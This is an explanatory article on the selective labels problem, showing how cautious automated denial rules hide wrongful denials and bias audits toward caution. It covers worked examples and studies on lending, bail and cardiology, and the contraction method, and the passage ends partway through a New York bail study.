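# Selective labels and the hidden harms of cautious automated defaults

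## Why a denied case leaves no evidence of error

Lenders, insurers, banks and public agencies use software to decide which applications, claims and payments to approve. Much of this software follows a *cautious default*, a rule that denies, defers or holds a case unless the system's confidence is high enough to approve it. Such a rule can approve a case that goes badly, such as a loan that the borrower never repays, or turn away a case that would have gone well. The institution usually learns that a loan went bad, but it usually doesn't learn that a rejected applicant would have repaid, because without a loan there is no repayment to record.

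Researchers call this gap the *selective labels problem*. In machine learning, a label is a recorded outcome, and labels are selective when they exist only for cases that an earlier decision approved. The problem occurs wherever a decision also determines which outcomes can be observed. A judge who refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have returned to court. In neurology, treatment decisions determine which patients have a recovery outcome to observe, according to *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026).

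Denial is the simplest cautious default, as when a lender's scoring model rejects every application below a cut-off. Deferral sends the case elsewhere or asks for more information. An insurer's software for prior authorisation (the check before the insurer agrees to pay, and the subject of Medicare's WISeR pilot) may pass a request for a scan to a human reviewer or ask the doctor for further records. A hold stops a case already under way, as when a bank freezes a transfer that resembles fraud until the customer phones to confirm it. Deferred and held cases leave more evidence than denied ones because some are eventually approved. But the patients and customers who complete the process are probably not typical of those who give up, and an eventual approval doesn't record any harm the wait caused.

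### What the records contain

Let X be the features of a case, meaning everything the institution has on file about it. Let D be the decision, with D = 1 for an approval and D = 0 for a denial. Let Y(1) be 1 if the case would go well if approved, and 0 if it would go badly. Y(1) is a *potential outcome*, which is what would happen to a case under a given decision, whether or not anyone made that decision. Every case has a Y(1), even a denied one, but the institution sees it only when D = 1.

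Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, apply this framework to automated decisions in general and spell out what it takes for granted. The outcome that follows a real approval has to be the Y(1) of that case, and one case's Y(1) must not depend on what the institution decides about other cases. That last condition can fail: a bank that doubled its lending in a small town might change everyone's chances of repaying. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, discusses a further condition, that the outcome depend on the decision and not on who or what made it. In his lending example Y(0), the outcome after a denial, has a known value and drops out of the analysis, since a loan that nobody made cannot default. (Codings differ between papers. D'Amour writes 0 for an approval and 1 for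 a denial.)

Cases fall into four groups, based on whether they are approved or denied and whether they would go well or badly if approved. Suppose an institution handles 10,000 cases, approves 7,000 and sees 350 of those go badly.

| | Goes well if approved, Y(1) = 1 | Goes badly if approved, Y(1) = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, D = 1 | 6,650 | 350 | 7,000 |
| Denied, D = 0 | ? (wrongful denials) | ? | 3,000 |

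The institution knows only the total for the denied row. Further analysis of its outcome data can't divide the 3,000 cases into good and bad outcomes, because none of them was approved. A *wrongful denial* is the denial of a case that would have turned out well if approved, and the number of wrongful denials is one of the two blanks.

The importance of the missing outcomes depends on what share of the denied cases would have gone badly. If that share is 80%, the rule denied mostly bad cases, but if it is only 20%, the rule denied mostly good ones.

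| | 80% of the denied would have gone badly | 20% of the denied would have gone badly |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, went well | 6,650 | 6,650 |
| Approved, went badly | 350 | 350 |
| Denied, would have gone badly | 2,400 | 600 |
| Denied, would have gone well | 600 | 2,400 |
| All good cases | 7,250 | 9,050 |
| Share of good cases denied | 8.3% | 26.5% |

The rule could be turning away about one good case in twelve or more than one in four, and the institution's records would be identical either way: 7,000 approvals with a 5% failure rate, and 3,000 denials with no recorded outcome. An auditor could not tell from these records which rate is true. The records do set *bounds* on the number of wrongful denials, which are limits the true number cannot cross if the stated assumptions hold. But with no assumption about the quality of the denied cases, the bounds are as wide as possible, from 0 to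 3,000.

D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that hoped to use machine learning in microlending. When the model refused a loan that a human loan officer had made, he could check its decision against the repayment data, but no such data existed when the model approved a loan that an officer had refused. Past records are therefore much more useful for testing a proposal to lend less than a proposal to lend more. He also points out that a default mostly hurts the lender, while refusing a good loan mostly hurts the applicant.

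### Wrongful, improper and harmful denials

A denial can be wrongful without breaking any rule, as when a lender with a cut-off score of 620 rejects an applicant with 610 who would have paid every instalment. An *improper denial*, by contrast, is incorrect under the institution's own rules, given the facts of the case. If an insurer covers a scan after six weeks of physiotherapy, and its software overlooks notes showing that the patient has completed eight, the refusal is improper whatever the scan would have shown.

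A reviewer who reopens the insurer's file can find the mistake, because the file contains both the rule and the facts, but a reviewer of the lender's file will find nothing wrong. An institution could therefore eliminate improper denials and still turn away 26.5% of its good cases.

Y(1) also doesn't measure what the denial did to the person. Suppose two denied applicants would both have repaid. One borrows from another bank the same week, and the other loses the van he needs for work. Each counts as one wrongful denial, though the harm is very unequal. A denial may even leave someone better off, if he would have defaulted and is spared the debt. Studying harm requires another outcome, W, that measures how the person fares afterwards in income, health or housing. The effect of approval is W(1) − W(0), the difference between that outcome with approval and without it. For someone the institution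 denied, a researcher could collect W(0) but could not observe W(1).

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two examples, one taken from earlier work in economics. A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella does not affect the rain. A physician deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know what effect the drug will have. A lender worried about its losses is closer to the umbrella case, and a regulator worried about the people the lender refuses is closer to the physician's.

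What a denial hides also depends on what the institution is offering. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, separate "selective opportunity", such as a loan or release on bail, from "selective intervention", such as tutoring for pupils at risk of failing. With an opportunity, the institution wants to know the risk if it says yes, which a denial hides. With an intervention, it wants to know the risk if it does nothing. A school that refuses a pupil tutoring can see whether the pupil fails, but not whether tutoring would have prevented it.

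### Why this is not ordinary missing data

Statisticians have good tools for missing data. If a freezer breaks down and ruins a tenth of a hospital's blood samples, the surviving samples still resemble the lost ones. If older patients skip follow-up appointments more often, and age is on file, an analyst can give extra weight to the older patients who did attend. This reweighting works only if cases with known outcomes resemble cases with missing outcomes that share the same recorded features. It also needs *overlap*, which means that every kind of case had some chance of having its outcome recorded. Selective labels tend to violate both requirements, because outcomes are recorded only for approved cases, and approval depends on somebody's judgement about what the outcome would be.

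Past decisions usually rest partly on *unrecorded information*, meaning facts that influenced the decision and also bear on the outcome, but are absent from the data. For example, a loan officer hears an applicant explain a gap in employment and decides whether to believe him. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes the shortcut of assigning jailed defendants the crime risk of released defendants with the same recorded features. This shortcut fails if judges also jailed people because of unrecorded facts, since the two groups then differ in ways the data don't show.

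In the example of 10,000 cases, a crude version of this shortcut would apply the 5% failure rate of the approved cases to the denied ones. That gives 2,850 wrongful denials, or 30% of all good cases, but it assumes that whoever made the denials had no skill at telling good cases from bad. Assuming that every denial was correct gives zero. Each figure comes from an assumption about the denied cases, not from data on them. There is reason to doubt the higher figure, at least in consumer lending. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) tracked applicants' other debts through their credit reports and found higher default rates among those whom lenders had rejected.

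Unrecorded information can shift an estimate or, worse, reverse a model's ranking. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms from emergency-department patients, using only those whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. Among those patients, the models predicted who would need a stent or bypass with an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Among patients who did not have the test, the same models scored 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing, at predicting death and other major cardiac events within 30 days.

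In Schubert and his co-authors' explanation, doctors give a patient with a normal-looking ECG the invasive test only if something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, normal-looking ECGs therefore go together with disease that the doctor suspected on other grounds, and a model trained on those patients treats a normal-looking ECG as a warning sign. Among untested patients, that association disappears or reverses. Schubert and his co-authors acknowledge that cardiac events are an imperfect stand-in for missed disease. But models that they trained on types of heart attack clearly visible on an ECG maintained their performance, at 0.680 to 0.709, so the stand-in is probably not the main problem.

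Overlap fails when an institution never approves some kinds of case. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. An analyst cannot give extra weight to released murder defendants if there are none, even if the file contains everything the judge knew. A model trained on the available outcomes estimates P(Y(1) = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance of a good outcome among approved cases like this one, but the institution needs P(Y(1) = 1 | X), the chance among all such cases. If nobody approved any of them, the model can only extrapolate from other kinds of case.

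De-Arteaga and her co-authors looked for this failure in data from the child maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers choose which reports to investigate. Investigating a report corresponds to approving a case, since the county data show whether a child went into care only for investigated reports. On the real data, the model trained on investigated reports gave fairly low risk scores to the reports that workers confidently dismissed, which was reassuring. The researchers then built a partly artificial version of the data in which the dismissed reports were safe by construction. The model's predictions did not carry over to those reports, and testing it on investigated reports alone did not reveal the fault.

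When an institution trains its next model on the outcomes of its last one, the outcomes of denied cases are missing from the new training data too. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, Steging and Zbiegień (2026) worry that past refusals with unknowable outcomes in Pennsylvania bail records would shape a model's advice in future cases.

### From verification bias to selective labels

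Medical statisticians studied this problem well before machine learning researchers did. Schubert and colleagues trace it to work by Ransohoff and Feinstein in 1978 and by Begg and Greenes in 1983 on what became known as *verification bias*, the error in a diagnostic test's measured accuracy that arises when only some patients also get the definitive test for the illness.

Suppose that 1,000 patients take a cheap test and 200 test positive. Doctors send 160 of the positives for a biopsy, which finds disease in 80. They send only 40 of the 800 negatives, and find disease in 4. Among the 84 patients with confirmed disease, the cheap test detected 80, or 95%. Begg and Greenes's correction applies the rate found in each group to the whole of that group, giving 100 ill patients among the 200 positives (half) and 80 among the 800 negatives (a tenth). By this estimate, the test detected 100 of 180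 ill patients, or 56%. The correction is valid if doctors chose whom to biopsy based on the test result alone. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that it can be wrong when other information about the patient also influenced the choice. If doctors picked those 40 negatives because they looked unwell, then a tenth is too high a rate for the remaining 760, and 56% is too low.

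Credit scoring developed its own techniques for this problem, called *reject inference*, which assign outcomes to rejected applicants. Lenders build their scoring models on past borrowers but apply them to all applicants, and *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes the resulting loss of accuracy. A long-standing remedy reweights the accepted applicants to represent the whole applicant pool. It assumes that acceptance is unrelated to the chance of default among applicants with the same recorded features, but a competent loan officer violates this assumption. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) surveyed earlier work and found no empirical study in which reweighting brought a significant improvement.

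*The Selective Labels Problem*, a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, gave the problem its present name and described its general form, with bail as the main example. Its method, called *contraction*, uses differences in *leniency*, the share of comparable cases that a decision-maker approves. It tests a stricter rule on the cases that a lenient decision-maker approved, where outcomes are known.

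Full automation removes that disagreement. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies models that alter the population they score. In its set-up, software computes a score from X, approves every case at or above a threshold, and receives outcomes only for approved cases. Unlike a human reviewer, such a rule uses nothing outside X, so an institution that keeps its inputs has no unrecorded information to worry about. But the rule eliminates overlap entirely. Two loan officers might have disagreed about an applicant just below the threshold, and one might have made the loan and learned whether the applicant repaid it, whereas the software always rejects that applicant.

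## How audits of approved cases favour caution

Auditors usually judge an automated system by its failure rate among approvals, precision, recall, AUC and calibration. Some of these measures need outcomes for approved cases only. Others need outcomes for every case, and computing them on approved cases alone is a mistake that still produces a normal-looking number. This matters because, as Liu and colleagues observe, developers test most automated decision systems for predictive accuracy and nobody is accountable for the results in use.

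### What each measure needs

In the earlier example, an institution handles 10,000 cases and approves 7,000, of which 350 go badly. Its failure rate among approvals is 5%, and its *precision*, the share of approvals that go well, is 95%. Both figures are correct whatever would have happened to the 3,000 denied cases, but they describe only approved cases. Official error rates often have this form, such as the payment error rate in US food assistance, which covers only households that receive benefits. Calculating the institution's 70% approval rate requires no outcome data. Neither does comparing approval rates between groups, which is why *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves that measure of fairness out of its analysis.

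*Recall* is the share of all good cases that the rule approves. The denominator includes good cases that were denied, which nobody observed. If an auditor counts only approved cases, recall is 100% by construction, and no auditor would report that. A subtler version of this error is easier to make. Suppose a bank tests a new scoring model on its past borrowers and finds that the model would approve 87% of those who repaid. That 87% is the model's recall only among people the bank's old rule had already approved.

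Recall is a reasonable measure when outcomes can be observed regardless of the decision. The Epic Sepsis Model, for example, is a hospital warning system. Hospitals generally find out who has sepsis whether or not the system raises an alert, so outside researchers could establish that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a figure Liu and colleagues cite.

*AUC*, also called AUROC, is the share of pairs of one good case and one bad that a score ranks correctly. The approved cases form about 2.3 million pairs. If 80% of the denied cases would have gone badly, all 10,000 cases form 19.9 million pairs, and the auditor has checked 12% of them. Suppose the score ranks 70% of pairs correctly among approved cases and would do equally well among denied ones. If the institution approved strictly by score, every approved case outranks every denied case. The AUC for all cases is then 0.93 if 80% of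 the denied cases would have gone badly, and 0.77 if 20% would. If only 5% would have, the same rate as among approvals, it is 0.62. The approved-only figure of 0.70 can therefore be too low or too high.

| Measure | Approved cases only | All cases, if 80% of the denied would have gone badly | All cases, if 20% would have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate among approvals | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 95% | 95% | 95% |
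| Recall | 100% | 91.7% | 73.5% |
| Share of bad cases denied | 0% | 87.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of decisions that were right | 95% | 90.5% | 72.5% |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

A score is *calibrated* if, among cases with a predicted 90% chance of going well, 90% do. When software approves strictly by score, an auditor can check this only above the cut-off. When people decide, approved and denied cases can share a score, but they may differ in other ways. Suppose loan officers approve 1,000 applicants with a predicted 90% chance of repaying, and 900 repay. The officers also turn away 500 applicants with the same score because of something they heard at interview, and 350 of those would have repaid. The score looks calibrated among the approved applicants, but if all 1,500 had been approved, only 1,250 of them, or 83%, would have repaid.

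In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) prove a general version of this result. Their main example is police searches, where a search corresponds to an approval because it reveals whether someone carried contraband. Officers search people whose behaviour looks suspicious, but the data don't record that behaviour, so a model trained on searches overestimates how many people in the whole population carry contraband. The model overestimates whatever outcome the decision-makers were looking for. In lending that outcome is repayment, so an auditor who applied a model trained on approved loans to denied applicants would count too many wrongful denials.

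A lender that discriminates against a group by holding it to a higher standard approves only the group's strongest applicants. Their repayment record makes the whole group look more creditworthy than it is, so a model trained on that record favours the group. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". The model can instead inherit the lender's bias if the analyst records the unknown outcome of every denied case as a failure, or trains the model to imitate past decisions.

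Missing outcomes can also reverse a comparison between two models. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) describes a hypothetical population in which only 25% of cases have recorded outcomes, half of them successes and half failures. One model predicts failure for everyone and another predicts success for everyone, so each is wrong on half the recorded cases. If every hidden case is a failure, the pessimistic model is wrong about 12.5% of the population and the optimistic one about 87.5%. If every hidden case is a success, the figures swap. More data of the same kind would not settle which model is better. (Mansouri states the result for the average loss among the worst-predicted half of cases, where the better model scores 0.25 and the worse one 1.)

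### Why a stricter rule looks better

Now suppose the institution raises its cut-off and denies the 1,000 lowest-scoring cases it used to approve. Of those, 150 would have gone badly and 850 well. It then raises the cut-off again and denies another 1,000, of which 100 would have gone badly.

| | Approved | Went badly | Failure rate among approvals | Good cases denied, if 80% of the original denials were bad | Good cases denied, if 20% were |
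|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cut-off | 7,000 | 350 | 5.0% | 600 (8.3%) | 2,400 (26.5%) |
| Higher | 6,000 | 200 | 3.3% | 1,450 (20.0%) | 3,250 (35.9%) |
| Higher still | 5,000 | 100 | 2.0% | 2,350 (32.4%) | 4,150 (45.9%) |

The failure rate falls from 5% to 2%, which looks like a large improvement. But the institution has denied 1,750 more good cases to avoid 250 bad ones. That might be a sensible trade if a bad case costs far more than a good one brings in, though the failure rate can't show whether it is.

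Suppose approved cases fail at rate f, and a stricter rule removes a share s of them that fail at rate m. The new failure rate among approvals is (f − sm) / (1 − s), which is lower than f whenever m is higher than f. The rule will meet that condition if its score has some ability to identify likely failures among the lowest-scoring approvals. A useless score would remove cases at random and leave the rate roughly unchanged, and only a score that ranked those cases backwards would raise it. The stricter rule can't reduce wrongful denials, because it only adds denials and never reverses an old one.

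A lender has some protection against this drift because it will probably notice the lost income from the 1,750 good loans it no longer makes. An insurer or a benefits agency saves money when it denies a claim, so it may see a fall in approvals as good news. Any of these institutions can count the extra wrongful denials only because its old rule approved those cases. Once the stricter rule has run for a few years, recent records will contain no cases like them.

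### Evidence from lending and cardiology

Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, compared testing models on funded applicants alone, as a bank would, with testing them on all applicants. They used 7,414 personal-loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank had funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Nobody knows how the other applicants would have fared, so the researchers estimated every applicant's chances of funding and of default from the real data, then simulated decisions and outcomes from those chances. They trained models on the simulated data, mostly using outcomes from funded applicants alone, and tested each model both ways.

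Testing on funded applicants overstated the AUC of models trained only on funded applicants, including models that reweighted those applicants to resemble the whole pool. For every model, it also understated the gap in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged areas and other applicants. An auditor could easily avoid the second error, since measuring the gap requires only predictions, not outcomes, and a bank can make predictions for every applicant.

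The AUCs differed by at most a few hundredths. But the simulation based its funding decisions only on recorded features, so the distortion came from the different mix of applicants in the funded group, not from unrecorded information.

The ECG study by Schubert and colleagues shows that the problem can get much worse when decision-makers know things that are missing from the data. Their three models ranked tested patients well but did worse than guessing on untested ones. The data covered 2,437 emergency visits that led to catheterisation and 65,854 that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. An audit limited to patients with a definitive result would have covered under 4% of those visits, and all three models would probably have passed.

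A hypothetical example shows how the ranking can reverse. Suppose 1,000 patients have normal-looking ECGs, and 50 of them have a heart condition that an ECG can't detect. Doctors test 40 of those 50 because of their symptoms, along with 95 of the other 950. Of the 135 tested patients, 30% have the condition, compared with 5% of the whole group and about 1% of the untested. Suppose another 1,000 patients have mildly abnormal ECGs, 200 of whom have the condition, and doctors test nearly all of them. A model trained on the tested patients will estimate the risk at 30% for a normal-looking ECG and 20% for a mildly abnormal one, when the true figures are 5% and 20%.

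Schubert and colleagues tested this explanation with a second dataset of 19,955 ECGs from patients in Chongqing, China, all of whom had undergone an invasive examination of their arteries. They trained a separate model for each diagnosis and applied the models to the untested patients from the first dataset. One model predicted heart attacks caused by a blocked artery, which tend to show on an ECG. Among the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 2.7% had a major cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 30.5% of the tenth it scored highest.

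Another model, which predicted unstable angina, a condition that can leave an ECG normal, tended to give higher-risk patients lower scores. The event rate was 34.3% among the patients it scored lowest and 5.7% among those it scored highest, and its AUROC was 0.310. A model trained on a broad diagnosis that included both conditions had an AUROC of 0.517, barely better than guessing.

In the researchers' simulations, the reversal occurred only when testing was selective and the ECG couldn't show some of the disease. When 70% of cases were undetectable and doctors targeted their testing fully, the AUC among untested patients fell to 0.38. The researchers had calculated the ideal score for tested patients directly, so a larger sample would not have helped. Reweighting the tested patients by their ECGs alone did not prevent the reversal. It worked only when it also used the clinical information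 behind the doctors' choices, which real datasets tend to lack.

### Retraining on one's own approvals

Many institutions regularly retrain their models on recent outcomes, but with selective labels this corrects only the mistakes that led to approvals. Suppose a lender approves anyone its model gives at least a 90% chance of repaying. The model rates one group of applicants at 95% when the truth is 80%, and another group at 80% when the truth is 95%. The lender approves the overrated group, sees a fifth of them default, and lowers their rating in the next model. It denies the underrated group, so it never sees whether they would have repaid and has no reason to change their rating. The errors were balanced at the start, but after retraining only the overly pessimistic one remains.

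*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* proves that retraining can increase caution as far as the model allows. In its example, 90% of applicants are type A, 10% are type B, and all would repay. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, which can be zero or positive. The score is θ for type B and −θ for type A, and the lender approves any score of at least zero. At θ = 0 the lender approves everyone, and retraining on complete data would set θ to this value. At any positive θ the lender approves only type B. Because all of them repay, retraining on approvals favours a still higher θ, and θ rises to the largest value permitted. The lender then has a failure rate of zero but denies 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid.

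The example is contrived. The model has only one number, so it can't raise its estimate for type B without lowering it for type A. A more flexible model might have predicted that type A would repay too, but that prediction would still be a guess, since no type A applicant ever gets a loan.

A simulation in the same paper is closer to real lending. In each of 400 rounds, 100,000 applicants sought loans, and the lender approved those whose predicted chance of repaying was at least 50%, then retrained its model. Applicants' credit scores also shifted in response to the model. Retraining only on approved applicants produced a model noticeably different from the one complete data would have produced. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly, because the earlier approvals had followed similar rules and so left similar gaps in the data.

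The paper's own method assumes close to the worst about each denied applicant, within limits set by repayment among similar approved applicants, and its result was the closest to the one from complete data. To set those limits, a lender must know how sharply repayment can differ between similar applicants, which it can't learn with a strict cut-off. In one version, the researchers estimated this by approving a few applicants at random, which also directly breaks the retraining loop.

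### Blame for visible mistakes

The people who make or review decisions face the same imbalance. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he couldn't pay the $7,500 bail. If the judge had released him and he had failed to appear, everyone would have known of her mistake, but she ran no such risk by setting bail he couldn't pay.

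Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, builds this imbalance into a model of how judges set bail. A judge can demand money bail, which may keep the defendant in jail, or grant release without payment, which Albright calls lenient bail. The judge takes the blame if a defendant on lenient bail commits a crime or misses court, but the judge's strictness looks justified if a defendant who paid bail does the same. Detention also has a downside for the judge, but a smaller one.

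For example, suppose money bail leads to detention half the time, and the judge gives a detention a weight of 2 and blame for a bad release a weight of 10. The expected weight is then 1 for money bail and 10 times the chance of misconduct for lenient bail, so she sets money bail whenever that chance is above 10%. If the weight on blame fell to 5, her threshold would rise to 20%, though her view of the defendant had not changed.

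A 2011 Kentucky law provided a test. Pretrial officers in the state already scored defendants from 0 to 24 on a checklist and could tell the judge by phone whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above). From June 2011, the law recommended lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The scoring stayed the same, and a judge could overrule the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk". Before the law, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges granted lenient bail in only 32%.

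Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31% among low- and moderate-risk defendants, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. She then compared defendants just below and just above the line between 13 and 14 points. After the law, those below the line received lenient bail more often, by 12.7 percentage points. But the gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, partly because more of the defendants above the line had felony convictions. The difference between the two gaps, 6.2 percentage points, is her first estimate of the recommendation's effect. This is a rise of about 40%, since judges granted lenient bail to only 16% of defendants with 14 points.

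Albright reads this as a change in liability. After the law, a judge whose released defendant committed a crime could blame the legislature. The rival explanation is that the recommendation changed judges' beliefs about risk. In its simple form, this explanation predicts no effect, because the risk levels were already available before the law. However, the law also required judges to consider those levels, and some may previously have ignored them.

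To estimate how often judges were already using the risk levels before the law, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. Crossing it changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 points after, which implies that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a rise of 30–40%. She also examined people charged with misdemeanours who had a score of zero. Judges had little need for a label to see that these defendants were low risk, but lenient bail still rose by 14 to 15 points, from 66%.

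These tests make it unlikely that newly consulted risk labels explain most of the effect. They are weaker evidence for liability as the cause, because Albright doesn't observe blame. Judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because overruling it took slightly more effort. They may also have taken the law as a sign that "moderate" risk was lower than they had thought, though that wouldn't explain the rise among obviously safe defendants. The study measures judges' decisions, not what released defendants went on to do, so it can't establish how many earlier refusals were wrongful.

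If Albright is right about liability, a recommendation to deny should make approval riskier for the person who grants it. Her evidence for this is anecdotal. She quotes a school therapist on the difficulty of overruling software that has rated someone high risk: "you're just going to let them go?" A reviewer who wants to approve a case that a cautious default has flagged faces much the same difficulty. Albright also cites research by David Hausman on US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release. But the risk predictions changed at the same time, so the fall can't be attributed to removing the recommendations alone.

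## Contraction: testing a stricter rule on a lenient reviewer's cases

Contraction relies on some reviewers being more lenient than others, because the lenient ones learn the outcomes of cases that the strict ones would have denied. *The Selective Labels Problem* introduced the method as a way to compare predictive models with human decision-makers, and reported tests on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

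The method starts with the most lenient set of real decisions available and only removes approvals, because past records can show what a stricter rule would have achieved but not what a more lenient one would have.

### The steps, with an example

Suppose an institution assigns cases to its reviewers at random and is considering a cautious default that would approve 70% of cases. Contraction estimates how many of those approvals would fail.

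1. Find the reviewer with the highest approval rate. Say she received 1,000 cases and approved 900.
2. Keep the 900 cases she approved, of which 90 failed. Set aside the 100 she denied.
3. Rank the 900 cases by the risk score that the default would give them.
4. Remove the riskiest cases until the number left matches the default's approval rate. Since 70% of 1,000 is 700, this means removing 200.
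5. Count the failures among the cases left and divide by all 1,000. If 55 of the 200 removed cases failed, 35 failures remain, and the estimated failure rate is 3.5%.

If the lenient reviewer approved A of N cases and the default's approval rate is r, the auditor removes A − rN cases. The failure rate in step 5 is a share of all cases, including denied ones. Among the 700 approvals, the failure rate is 5%.

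The institution can now compare the default with an equally strict human reviewer. Suppose a colleague received another 1,000 cases and approved 700, and 50 of those failed, or 5% of all 1,000 cases. At the same approval rate, the default would have led to 15 fewer failures.

The institution knows the outcomes of the 200 removed cases because the lenient reviewer approved them, so contraction doesn't require guessing them. She may have relied on something she heard in an interview and never wrote down, but the outcomes of the people she approved reflect it. The method can therefore work even when unrecorded information influenced both the decisions and the outcomes. Such information would undermine an analysis that matched denied cases to approved ones with similar files.

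### Pricing the extra caution

Of the 200 removed cases, 55 failed and 145 went well. The default would wrongly deny those 145, which the lenient reviewer approved, so it would turn away about 2.6 good cases for each failure it prevented. Using contraction to measure the harm of caution is an inference from its arithmetic, since its original purpose was to estimate the failures that remain.

The auditor can also remove the cases in smaller batches, to see how the price changes as the rule gets stricter.

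| Cases approved | Failures left | Failures prevented by the last 100 denials | Good cases lost in the last 100 denials | Good cases lost per failure prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 90 | | | |
| 800 | 55 | 35 | 65 | 1.9 |
| 700 | 35 | 20 | 80 | 4.0 |
| 600 | 23 | 12 | 88 | 7.3 |

Suppose a bad loan costs a lender as much as three good loans earn. Cutting approvals from 900 to 800 prevents 35 failures, which is worth 105 good loans, and gives up 65 good loans. Cutting them from 800 to 700 prevents another 20 failures, worth 60 good loans, but gives up 80. The lender would do best to stop at 800, even before counting the harm to applicants. Comparing only 900 with 700 would miss this, because the full cut still produces a net gain of 20 good loans.

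The 145 wrongful denials are a minimum. If the default would also deny the 100 cases that the lenient reviewer denied, between zero and 100 of those might have gone well. The default therefore wrongly denies between 145 and 245 of every 1,000 cases, or 18% to 27% of all good cases. With just the default's own records, an auditor could only narrow the share to between zero and 31%.

A stricter reviewer's cases would give a weaker minimum. The lenient reviewer's records show that at least 810 of her 1,000 cases would go well if approved, but her stricter colleague's records show this for only 650 of his. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves in general that the most lenient decision-maker sets the lower bound, provided the same person is the most lenient about every kind of case. If one loan officer is generous to the self-employed and another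 to recent graduates, an auditor would learn more by using each officer's records for the group that officer favours.

### Conditions for a reliable estimate

Contraction requires that cases reach reviewers at random, or nearly so. If a supervisor sends the simple applications to the lenient reviewer, her approvals will do unusually well, and contraction will make the default look safer than it is. An auditor can check whether different reviewers received cases with similar recorded features. That check would miss sorting based on something absent from the file, so the auditor also needs to find out how the office assigned cases.

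Reviewers must also differ in leniency. If the most lenient one approved only 72% of her cases, contraction could not test a default that approves 80%. It could test one that approves 70%, but it would measure the effects of denial for only 20 cases in every 1,000.

The lenient reviewer needs a large caseload for these estimates to be precise. With 1,000 cases, the 3.5% failure rate has a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points from chance alone. The 72.5% share of the 200 extra denials that were wrongful has a margin of about 6 points. If she had handled only 100 cases, the estimated failure rate could be anywhere from roughly zero to 7%.

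Small caseloads also make it hard to tell who is lenient. If 50 reviewers each received 100 cases and applied the same standard, approving 80% on average, the highest approval rate among them would probably be close to 89% by luck. The reviewer with that rate would look lenient but would only have received an easier batch of cases, and contraction would again make the default look too safe. An auditor can reduce this problem by pooling several lenient reviewers, or by using half of each reviewer's cases to measure leniency and the other half for contraction.

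Finally, the default must deny the cases the lenient reviewer denied. The calculation above counts her 100 denials towards the default's 300. Suppose the default would approve 40 of them. Its 700 approvals would then include only 660 of the 900 cases she approved, so another 40 of those cases would have to be removed. If 5 of these had failed, 30 failures would remain among the 660. But nobody knows how many of the 40 cases she denied would fail, so the true failure rate could be anything from 3% to 7%.

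This kind of disagreement is likely when the reviewer relied on unrecorded information. She may have turned down an applicant because his explanation seemed inconsistent, while the model's inputs show only a good credit history. However, the auditor can measure the disagreement by scoring the 100 denied cases, which doesn't require knowing their outcomes. The possible error is also small if the reviewer denied very few cases.

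The count of wrongful denials depends less on this condition than the failure rate does. The auditor can apply the default's actual cut-off to the 900 approved cases instead of matching an approval rate. Any of these cases that went well but falls below the cut-off is a wrongful denial, whatever the default would do with the other 100.

### Misplaced caution among New York judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) applied this reasoning to bail decisions in New York City. The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested between November 2008 and November 2013 whose cases reached a decision on pretrial release. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released later failed to appear in court. State law required judges to consider only that risk, so the researchers trained a model to predict it from the defendant's age, current charge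 and criminal record. They reserved about 203,000 cases for a final check, trained the model on 80% of the rest and tested it on the remaining 110,938.

Which judge a defendant faced depended mostly on who was working that day. The researchers compared judges only within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, using 577 groups with at least five judges each. Once they allowed for place and time, defendants' recorded characteristics appeared unrelated to the judge's leniency. They then sorted the judges in each group into fifths by leniency. Pooling judges this way mattered because the average group had 909 cases and about 13 judges, or only about 70 cases per judge.

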